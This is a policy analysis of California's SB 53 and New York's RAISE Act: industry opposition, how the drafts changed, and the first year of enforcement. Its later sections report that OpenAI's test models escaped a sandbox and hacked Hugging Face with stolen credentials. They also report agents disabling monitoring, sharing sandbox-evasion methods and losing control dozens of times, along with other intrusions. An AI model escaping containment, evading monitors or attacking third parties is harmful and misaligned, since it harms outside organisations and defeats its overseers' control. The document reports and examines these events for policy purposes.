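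The trade associations softened their opposition less. In some cases they went from seeking a veto to asking for amendments, and in others they did not soften at all. Investors showed little sign of softening. Andreessen Horowitz went from lobbying against one bill to funding campaigns against the lawmakers who write such bills.

OpenAI had already called for federal rules in place of state ones when it opposed SB 1047. By the end of 2025, the idea had more money behind it, and on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI. Wiener called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He suggested SB 53 as a national standard.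 He also took the opposition to SB 53 from OpenAI and others as a healthy sign that the law was "actually doing something", although he had promoted it as asking companies for nothing new.

OpenAI changed course in August 2026, when its global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should go further by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and by mandating stronger cybersecurity throughout development. The post came a month after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then OpenAI had tightened its own controls at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

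Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, also saw a commercial motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the new duties eventually applied to more companies, the expense could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might also be necessary. Most startups would avoid that expense if the duties applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the framework duty does. OpenAI was now asking California to require its rivals to adopt controls like the ones it had just paid for, which is close to the reason Anthropic had given for supporting SB 53 a year earlier.

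## How the drafts changed and whether the argument explains the weaker opposition

Between July 2025 and March 2026, the sponsors of both bills dropped provisions that the industry had fought, while their case for the bills stayed much the same. The changes to the text therefore explain the softer opposition better than the argument that the bills enforce what developers had already promised. In California the two explanations are hard to separate, because most of the cuts also made that argument more accurate.

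### SB 53 from July to September 2025

The 8 July draft covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their revenue. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it required developers to describe their tests and safeguards "in specific detail", to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and to report any theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. From 2027 the attorney general could redefine which developers the bill covered. The draft left the size of the fines blank.

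On 16 July the committee made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement. A developer would have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, and give its reasons for releasing each new model. Fines ran from $10,000, for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, to $10 million for repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. But the committee exempted companies with revenue of $100 million or less. Its staff noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal it published on 7 July.

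The committee also added independent audits, starting in 2030. Each year an auditor would have checked whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and listed any passages too unclear to judge compliance. That list would have exposed the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in many frameworks, and the enacted law has no substitute for it.

The staff partly justified the audits by mistakenly citing the RAISE Act as a precedent, and called its audit requirement arguably the most significant difference between the two bills. New York's legislators had removed that requirement before they passed the bill in June, as MultiState recounts, but the staff had linked to an earlier version.

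Most of this was gone by 5 September. The table compares the main objections CalChamber and its allies raised in July with Wiener's September text.

| Objection in July | Text of 5 September |
|---|---|
| The attorney general could redefine who is covered | The Department of Technology may only recommend changes to the legislature |
| Developers had to describe tests and safeguards "in specific detail" | Developers describe how they "approach" each subject |
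| The definition of catastrophic risk was too broad | It covers single incidents only, with exemptions for public information and lawful federal activity |
| Each model needed a new transparency report | A system card is enough, with summaries of the results |
| Whistleblower protection covered contractors | It covers employees only |
| The ban on false statements had no test of intent | It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith |
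| The 15-day deadline for incident reports was too rigid | The deadline stays, but a developer may amend its report later |
| Companies had no 60-day period to correct violations | They still have none |
| The bill regulated developers by size, not models by risk | It still does, with the revenue threshold raised to $500 million |

Wiener also dropped the audits, barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models, and let developers send their internal-use assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold did not have to write a framework, but they still had to publish a short report on each model, report incidents, make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and respect the whistleblower protections.

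Two of the changes went against the developers. The July version gave a company 30 days to correct a minor, unknowing violation before it faced a fine, and capped that fine at $10,000. The September version cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million but removed the grace period and the lower penalty tiers, so a company could in principle be fined as much for a late document as for a dangerous breach. A court would have to weigh severity, but the bill had become harsher on minor violations, as CalChamber and its allies complained in September when they objected to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error.

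The other change matters more for the sponsors' argument. In July the bill required a developer to "write, implement" and publish its protocol. By September it also required the developer to "comply with" its own framework and made failing to do so a separate violation. Wiener strengthened the duty that enforced the companies' promises while removing the duties that went beyond them.

The legislative findings changed in the opposite direction. In finding (e) of the July draft, the legislature declared that AI developers "have already voluntarily committed" to creating safety protocols and releasing the results of risk assessments. The enacted law has the more cautious finding (l) instead. So the already-promised argument appeared most plainly in July, when the bill's requirements were heaviest.

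### The RAISE Act from introduction to amendment

When Bores introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, he set out four duties for AI companies in a memo: have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the third-party review requirement and the whistleblower protections before the June vote. Bores's office said New York's labour law already covered most, if not all, of the conduct in the whistleblower section.

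The version that passed in June was still stricter than anything in SB 53, as the text in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) makes clear. A large developer had to

- put in place "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and not deploy a model that would create such a risk;
- keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them;
- show the attorney general its safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required;
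- report the theft of model weights within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

The bill also covered smaller models that a company had trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the training cost more than $5 million. Besides fines of $10 million and $30 million, the attorney general could ask a court for an injunction.

The argument that companies had already promised to do what the bill required fitted the June version less well than Bores suggested. In Seoul, the companies promised to stop if they could not keep risks below thresholds they had set themselves. Under the June bill, a court would have decided whether a risk was "unreasonable", possibly after a disaster. A company could sincerely accept the promise and still object to a judge setting the limit. The bill also had no findings about voluntary commitments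 until New York's legislature adopted California's language in the chapter amendment.

After failing to stop the bill in the legislature, trade groups including NetChoice and the American Innovators Network were pressing Hochul in November to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). On 9 December Hochul sent the legislature a draft that crossed out the whole bill. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the draft replaced it with SB 53's language, with minimal changes. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the draft would remove key provisions the industry opposed.

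The sponsors resisted because they wanted a stronger law than California's and thought that law's text too diluted to accept, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). Over ten days of negotiation, they regained part of what they had lost. Hochul's draft capped the fine at $1 million for any violation, The American Prospect reported, whereas the final law allows $3 million for repeat violations. The final law also keeps the sponsors' 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and adds a supervisory office funded by the developers. Hochul made her signature conditional on these amendments, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

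It is less clear why Hochul wanted California's text. The American Prospect reported that the venture capitalist Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months, and the industry association Tech:NYC had recently held fundraisers for her. Bores blamed industry money. When Fox News asked about the changes for its article *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*, Hochul's office cited the absence of federal leadership on AI, and Hochul has since presented the law as a common benchmark with California's. She may have wanted both a uniform rule and less industry opposition, and the timing of the fundraisers can't show which mattered more.

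### When opposition changed

Throughout both campaigns, the sponsors argued that developers had already promised to do what the bills required, so that argument alone cannot explain why opposition was strong at some times and mild at others. A better predictor is whether the bill let a court judge a model's safety by a standard the developer had not written.

| Bill | Could a court judge whether a model was safe enough? | Response |
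|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Yes | OpenAI opposed it; Anthropic gave tentative support after amendments |
| SB 53, July 2025 | No | Trade associations opposed it, some unless amended; Anthropic was not yet a supporter |
| SB 53, September 2025 | No | The same associations kept their positions; Anthropic endorsed it |
| RAISE Act as passed, June to December 2025 | Yes | Trade groups pressed Hochul to reject it |
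| RAISE Act as agreed, 19 December 2025 | No | OpenAI and Anthropic supported it |

New York is the clearest comparison. In November, Bores said that the bill only put the companies' commitments into law, while trade groups were lobbying for a veto. By 19 December the bill's text had changed but the argument for it had not, and two of the largest developers announced their support. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that Chris Lehane of OpenAI told the New York Times that combining the two states was "a big step in the right direction".

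The comparison has weaknesses. The table partly compares different organisations, because the groups lobbying Hochul in November were trade associations and the supporters in December were developers. Accepting SB 53's rules in New York also added little burden for developers, because California had already enacted them. And the super PAC Leading the Future kept campaigning against Bores for months after the text changed, so the amendment did not win over everyone.

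In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three days after Wiener's September amendments, rather than in July, when the argument was most explicit. This timing suggests that the bill's text mattered, although Anthropic had called for a transparency law the day before Wiener published his July draft and was probably sympathetic from the start. The trade associations did not change their position when the sponsors repeated the argument or when Wiener conceded most of what the associations had asked for.

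### What the opponents said

CalChamber and its allies gave Wiener credit for the bill's contents. Comparing the bill with SB 1047, they wrote in July that they "greatly appreciate the effort to focus on transparency and liability". They did not mention what their members had promised. In September they thanked him for further amendments and asked for more.

In their July letter, the associations also came closest to answering the sponsors' argument directly. They objected that a developer "should not become beholden" to particular safeguards just because it had published them, if a better one became available. This rejects the sponsors' central assumption that a company can't complain about a law requiring it to keep the safeguards it has announced. The objection is only partly fair to SB 53, because a developer could adopt the better safeguard at any time if it published the change and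 a justification within 30 days. But a protocol written "in specific detail" would have needed frequent amendments, a problem that the looser September wording greatly reduced.

In a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in September, Anthropic cited the lessons of SB 1047 and the governor's working group, then said that the bill would formalise existing practices. That last point is the best evidence that anyone in the industry was persuaded by the argument that developers had already promised what the bill required. But it was one of several reasons Anthropic gave, and the company had heard a similar argument for SB 1047 without fully supporting that bill.

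Opponents in New York talked mostly about uniformity. Leading the Future said in a December advertisement that the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, and its spokesman said it wanted a consistent national framework, according to WSKG (2025). Julie Samuels of Tech:NYC defended Hochul's rewrite to Fox News as a step towards a de facto national standard.

These statements are imperfect evidence of motive. Asking for one national rule sounds better in public than objecting to the cost, and a group that wants no regulation at all has good reason to talk about a patchwork of state laws. But if companies had felt pressure from the argument, some would probably have tried to answer it by denying that they had made the promise or explaining why a legal duty was different. Apart from the remark about being beholden, they mostly ignored it.

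### Other explanations

The explanation that fits the most evidence is that the bills became weaker and dropped liability for harm. SB 1047 tied penalties to deaths, injuries and property damage, and the June version of the RAISE Act would have let the attorney general argue after a catastrophe that the developer should never have released the model. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do neither. OpenAI and Anthropic both became more favourable once that exposure was gone. The explanation fits CalChamber and its allies less well, because they called the change on liability an improvement but kept opposing SB 53. Their remaining complaints were about compliance costs, on which Wiener had given them only part of what they wanted.

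**The governor's working group.** Newsom had asked for an evidence-based approach, and he could hardly dismiss a bill built on the report he had commissioned. Opponents could not easily call the report the work of the bill's supporters, because Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had lobbied against SB 1047, as MultiState notes. CalChamber and its allies quoted the report repeatedly and asked Wiener to follow it more closely, so the dispute was now largely about how to regulate frontier models rather than whether to.

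The report recommended third-party assessment, and the committee had relied on it when adding audits, but Wiener still dropped them. New York had no working group of its own. That may be another reason the RAISE Act met more resistance, and it complicates any comparison between the states.

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, two days after Wiener's first major amendments. Its chapter on safety and security asks the developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework and report to the EU's AI Office on each model. A company that had to produce these documents for Europe could reuse much of the work in California, so the code made SB 53 cheaper to comply with in the same summer that opposition softened.

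But the code also gave companies a new reason to object. In August, OpenAI cited its decision to sign as grounds for California to exempt it from state requirements. In a statement on the New York State Senate's site, the New York sponsors drew the opposite conclusion from the signatures. Hochul received the stricter New York text anyway and replaced it. Meta refused to sign the code, so its polite response to SB 53 can't have come from a commitment under the code, although the EU AI Act still applied to it. The code probably made SB 53 easier for companies to accept without making them want it.

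Companies' wish for a uniform standard explains the weaker opposition in New York better than in California. Once SB 53 was law, a second statute with the same framework duty added little work, whereas the June version of the RAISE Act would have added a great deal. SB 53 had no other state law to match in September 2025, and the wish for uniformity was a reason to oppose it, since OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred federal rules.

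Congress may also have made companies more willing to negotiate. In the same week that Wiener rewrote SB 53, MultiState reported that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. After that, companies that had hoped Congress would block state regulation had to take California's bill more seriously. But the July opposition letters came after the vote, and none of the associations withdrew its opposition because of it.

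### How much the argument can explain

The argument that developers had already promised to do what the bills required explains little of the change in their positions, and the trade associations did not change sides. Most of the difference in opposition between 2024 and 2025 comes from changes in what the bills would have required and in what a developer stood to lose if something went wrong. In New York, the wish to have the same rules as California explains much of the rest.

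The argument may still have had some effect in California. It gave Anthropic a respectable public reason to support a bill that suited it commercially. It might also have made open opposition embarrassing for the companies that Wiener's office named, which would help explain why Google and Meta stayed off the lists of opponents and why OpenAI wrote to the governor without naming the bill. On this view, companies that had made the promises left public objections to their trade associations. But OpenAI openly opposed SB 1047 in August 2024, weeks after Wiener had published the argument in his letter to the two investment firms. Embarrassment did not stop OpenAI then, so it probably had other reasons to be quieter in 2025.

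The argument may also have helped the opponents. If a sponsor says that a bill only requires what companies already do, the companies can fairly ask him to remove anything that goes further. In July, CalChamber and its allies asked Wiener to drop the new transparency report and rely on "existing transparency practices such as model cards". By September, the bill let developers meet the requirement with a model card. Nothing in the letters shows that Wiener agreed to the change for this reason, but his argument made the request hard to refuse.

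A poll or message test could show whether the argument persuades anyone. The letters for and against SB 53 that the Assembly committee printed cite no such test, though campaigns often commission private polls without publishing them. A useful test would describe the same bill to randomly chosen groups of voters or legislative staff, tell one group that developers had already promised to do these things and another that developers themselves warn of catastrophe, and compare support. Even a strong result would show only that the argument wins votes. The argument could have helped the RAISE Act pass the legislature in June 2025, despite heavy lobbying, without softening any company's position.

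A researcher would need companies' internal records to learn why they acted as they did. The most useful would be emails and memos from the policy teams at OpenAI, Google and Meta between August 2024 and September 2025. The argument mattered if lobbyists advised against public opposition because the company had signed the Seoul commitments, but not if they advised that the bill was no longer worth fighting once the liability provisions were removed. Minutes of the trade associations' discussions would show whether members that had made the promises tried to moderate the joint letters. Wiener's and Hochul's negotiating files would show which concessions the industry asked for and what it offered in return. Lobbyists could also testify about these things under oath, which would be stronger evidence than what they tell reporters.

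A new audit bill could test the argument sooner. In February 2026 Wiener predicted that third-party audits could return under California's next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission independent reviews, but most developers have not. If the bill's sponsors say it codifies existing promises, and Anthropic supports it while developers that made no such promise oppose it, the argument would look stronger. If Anthropic opposes it too, its promises probably never had much to do with its support for SB 53.

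## The first year under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large frontier developer that breaks its own safety framework. In the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a second framework alongside the older one, and a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its frameworks over four releases. OpenAI's models also hacked another company, apparently without triggering any duty to report it. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the hack, but under laws older than SB 53.

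### Second frameworks

The sponsors had described safety frameworks as existing documents that lacked only a penalty for violations. But Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework days before SB 53 took effect and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a newer OpenAI document measure risk on different scales. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian account of reporting by Fortune, describes the newer document. In that document, OpenAI commits to rating each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Each rating determines which safeguards OpenAI has promised to apply. The Preparedness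 Framework instead uses named thresholds, such as "High" and "Critical". OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the basis for how it handles the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices fit what regulators require.

SB 53 doesn't settle which of the two documents OpenAI must obey. It defines a framework by its content, as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and it has no procedure for a developer to tell the state which document is official. OpenAI could argue that only the document it wrote with regulators in mind counts. The attorney general could reply that the Preparedness Framework also fits the definition, and is the one OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's own account supports the attorney general's argument, because if the newer document only explains how the older practices meet the rules, a court might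 treat the two as parts of one framework and hold OpenAI to both.

The answer matters because a company may write an ambitious voluntary policy for its staff, its customers and other developers, and a more guarded one for regulators. If only the guarded one is binding, SB 53 enforces promises the company wrote after it knew about the fine, rather than codifying its earlier promises, which remain as voluntary as they were in 2024. The law still applies indirectly to the voluntary policy, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company could therefore break the law by publishing a strict policy and secretly ignoring it, but not by openly weakening the policy.

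OpenAI seems to have written its newer framework for more than one regulator. Harmful manipulation is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but it is one of the risks in the European Union's Code of Practice, which OpenAI had said it would sign. A California court might therefore enforce the framework's promises about loss of control but not its promises about manipulation.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

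Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had long included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards for a model. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 did, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

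SB 53 did not prevent this change to the pledge. If only the Frontier Compliance Framework binds Anthropic, the company could rewrite its older policy without any legal duty. If the older policy also binds it, Anthropic only had to publish the change and justify it.

SB 53 probably had little to do with Anthropic's decision to drop its flat promise to pause. An attorney general can prove that a company broke a promise like that, so a cautious lawyer might want it out of any document a court could treat as binding. But the reported reason was competition, which would have put pressure on Anthropic even without SB 53, and the company already had a separate document for the regulators.

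The change is awkward for Anthropic's case for the law. When it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, Anthropic warned that without the law, competition might push developers to dial back their safety programmes. Five months later, with the law in force, Anthropic dialled back one of its own programmes. However, its warning was about safety and disclosure programmes in general, and SB 53 never required anyone to pause.

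KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* names four developers that, in the Future of Life Institute's judgement, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Wiener's office had said SB 53 would codify the promises of these same four companies. Some of them may have made the change before the law took effect. Still, the sponsors left the promise to pause out of the bill, and the companies then weakened or abandoned it.

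### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. In the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI wrote that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the cybersecurity safeguards for that level as a precaution.

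The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had graded the Seoul frameworks, argued that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without other safeguards that the same threshold triggered. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework requires these safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk. They are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

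OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said that the extra protections applied only when a model both posed a high cybersecurity risk and had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. Its tests and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, indicated that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that kind of autonomy.

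The Midas Project disputed both parts of the reply. It pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and it argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

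I think the weakest part of OpenAI's defence is how it handled uncertainty. It admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. On cybersecurity it treated doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards, but on autonomy it treated a lack of evidence as a reason not to. The framework may permit that difference, but if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, it would have had to add the protections even under its own reading of the clause.

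A court would face a harder question about the wording. Judges often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they are also often reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. SB 53 does not specify which approach applies. Its exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements could protect OpenAI from a charge of misleading the public about its compliance, but it covers only statements, and a developer can break its framework without saying anything false.

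The system card only explained the framework if the framework always meant what OpenAI says it meant. If the Midas Project read it correctly, OpenAI in effect changed its rule by describing it differently in the system card on the day of the release. If a court allowed this, a company could avoid publishing and justifying amendments by calling them clarifications.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the alleged breach was especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only that office can sue, so the Midas Project could publicise its complaint but not take it to court.

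### The complaints over GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a new complaint, this time under the Frontier Governance Framework. It covered the GPT-5.6 preview released in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in early September. The group said OpenAI had not published the promised risk levels for any of them. Capital reports that the system cards had no sections matching the framework's four categories and gave no level from one to three.

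OpenAI again disputed the accusation, saying that it complied with California law and that it invests heavily in assessing new risks and publishes the results in its system cards and frameworks. It had evaluated GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its Preparedness Framework and had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the framework's highest level.

For cyberattacks, the dispute may only be about labels, because OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra conveys roughly what a level from one to three would. The complaint has more substance on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess separately. OpenAI's documents on Astra discuss whether people can control and direct the model, and describe a system that monitors it for misaligned behaviour in real time. But without a level, an outsider can't tell whether those measures are the ones OpenAI promised for a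 model with Astra's degree of risk.

The September complaint is easier to check than the February one. Anyone can search a system card for a number, but whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work autonomously is a matter of expert judgement. The September case still depends on whether OpenAI's framework commits it to publish each model's level or only to assign one, since OpenAI might have assigned levels without publishing them.

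That would not be a complete answer under SB 53, which requires a large developer's report on a new model to summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the steps it took to fulfil its framework. If assigning the levels was one of those steps, omitting it from the report could violate this separate duty. OpenAI could respond that a summary need not include every intermediate rating. With three releases and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, the total would probably be a few million dollars at most, a small amount for a company of OpenAI's size.

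The two complaints also show how a second framework can expose a company to more criticism. In February, OpenAI had to defend one clause of the Preparedness Framework. By September it had published a second set of categories and levels, and its critics could compare each system card with both documents. A developer that wants to avoid such complaints can follow its framework more closely or write one with fewer checkable details. The first option is better, but SB 53 does nothing to encourage it beyond requiring frameworks to cover the ten subjects.

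### The hack that the law did not cover

The most serious event of the year was an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models. In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and it had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. KQED reported OpenAI's account of what followed. The models were in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment connected to the outside only through an internal service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

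The attack seems to have fallen outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. It hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe, so it could qualify only if the model deceived its developer to escape its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. KQED reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) cites a similar conclusion by Politico that the hack fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules.

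The exclusion may be narrower than these reports suggest, because it applies to a test designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to leave the sandbox or attack another company. An attorney general could therefore argue that the test was not designed to provoke the escape. The attorney general would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than exploiting a software flaw that nobody was watching, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such a case would be far from certain to succeed.

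A later disclosure fits the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If agents did this outside a test designed to provoke it, and the risk was serious enough, OpenAI would have had to tell the state.

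Outsiders would not necessarily know whether it did. KQED points out that reporting an incident to the Office of Emergency Services does not mean telling the public. SB 53 requires the office to publish anonymised totals each year, but only from 2027. A fine would be more visible because the attorney general has to sue to collect one. Press reports on his November suit mention no earlier penalty under SB 53.

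Wiener told KQED that he still thought the law was strong and that he had worked with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign, but he did not consider the work finished. Even the stricter reporting rule in his July 2025 draft, which covered any theft of model weights, would have missed this attack, because the models stole another company's credentials, not a developer's weights.

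In August 2026, OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, which would have closed part of the gap. According to The Next Web, OpenAI suggested a definition that covered conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition fits the attack on Hugging Face but would leave out an attack on the developer itself, although the state alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to the company's own critical systems. It might also leave out a case Capital describes, in which thousands of OpenAI agents posted about 18,000 messages on an old German wiki over six weeks and exchanged ways to get around their sandboxes.

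OpenAI could have bound itself without an amendment by writing the same monitoring duty into its own framework, which SB 53 would have made enforceable against it straight away. According to The Next Web, OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if the legislature declined to act. An amendment would also bind its competitors, which is a legitimate reason to prefer one. But that preference also suggests that even a company asking for stricter rules may not want to be the only one that has promised to follow them. OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and Politico doubted that there was time to pass the amendment.

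### California's suit against OpenAI

By the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

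California's Attorney General sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack that lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

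The case centers on whether OpenAI did what it promised. The state alleges that OpenAI repeatedly made misleading assurances to the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, and that it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The sponsors of SB 53 wanted to punish conduct much like this.

The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed its investigation. According to the complaint, as quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the company responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects employees who report serious AI risks, so this allegation concerns conduct close to what the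 act regulates.

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR notes that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, though Bonta's description of the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents" might suggest 80 similar attacks.

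OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems broke into places they should not have. No court has yet ruled on the state's allegations.

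### Why the state used older laws

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint's caption cites the statutes behind these two claims but not SB 53, and its opening pages don't name the act either.

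SB 53 could still enter the case through the first claim. The Unfair Competition Law's ban on *unlawful* practices lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of another statute, so the state could argue that OpenAI competed unfairly by breaking SB 53. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* describes the claim as one about unfair and fraudulent practices, which do not require a breach of another statute. If the state does rely on SB 53, the case would still rest mainly on a much broader law.

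The remedies may explain the choice.

| | SB 53's penalty section | Unfair competition claim |
|---|---|---|
| What the state must prove | A breach of a listed duty, such as failing to follow the framework | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | $2,500 per violation, sought from each defendant |
| Court order to change practices | None | Sought |
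| Giving up profits from the conduct | None | Sought |
| Who has sued | The attorney general alone may sue | The attorney general, and four nonprofits in a separate case |

The unfair competition penalties could be smaller than those under SB 53. If a court counted one violation for each of 80 loss-of-control incidents and fined both defendants for each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misleading statement, or each customer who saw one, the total could be far higher. But the state's main aim, the Associated Press reports, is a court order that makes OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices at issue. Under SB 53's penalty section, Bonta could have asked only for money.

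The older law also suits the facts better. To win a claim under SB 53 that OpenAI breached its framework, the state would have to identify the document that bound the company in July, find a clause on internal model testing, and prove that OpenAI broke it. Vague wording could defeat the claim at the second step. SB 53's ban on false statements about risk management covers only catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could argue that its assurances about sandboxes concerned ordinary security. An unfair competition claim can cover any misleading assurance to the public, including one in a blog post, and the nuisance claim does not require a promise from OpenAI.

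The state might be able to prove that OpenAI breached SB 53. A framework must cover the risks of internal use, so if OpenAI promised to monitor that use and did not, the allegation that it ignored its own policies could support a second case or an additional claim. To prove this, the state would need OpenAI's internal records, which the state says OpenAI has been slow to produce.

The state says it learned from OpenAI, after it had begun to investigate, that agents had escaped control more than 80 times. If SB 53's incident rule had required developers to report a loss of control that injured nobody, the Office of Emergency Services might have received reports of these incidents within 15 days of each discovery. The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk assessments that OpenAI must send to the same office could have contained a hint of the problem, but they do not cover individual incidents.

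On 12 November, four days before the state sued, four nonprofits also sued under the older law, naming Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. They could not have sued under SB 53 for a breach of a framework. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents beyond Hugging Face, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, which press coverage attributed to an Anthropic model.

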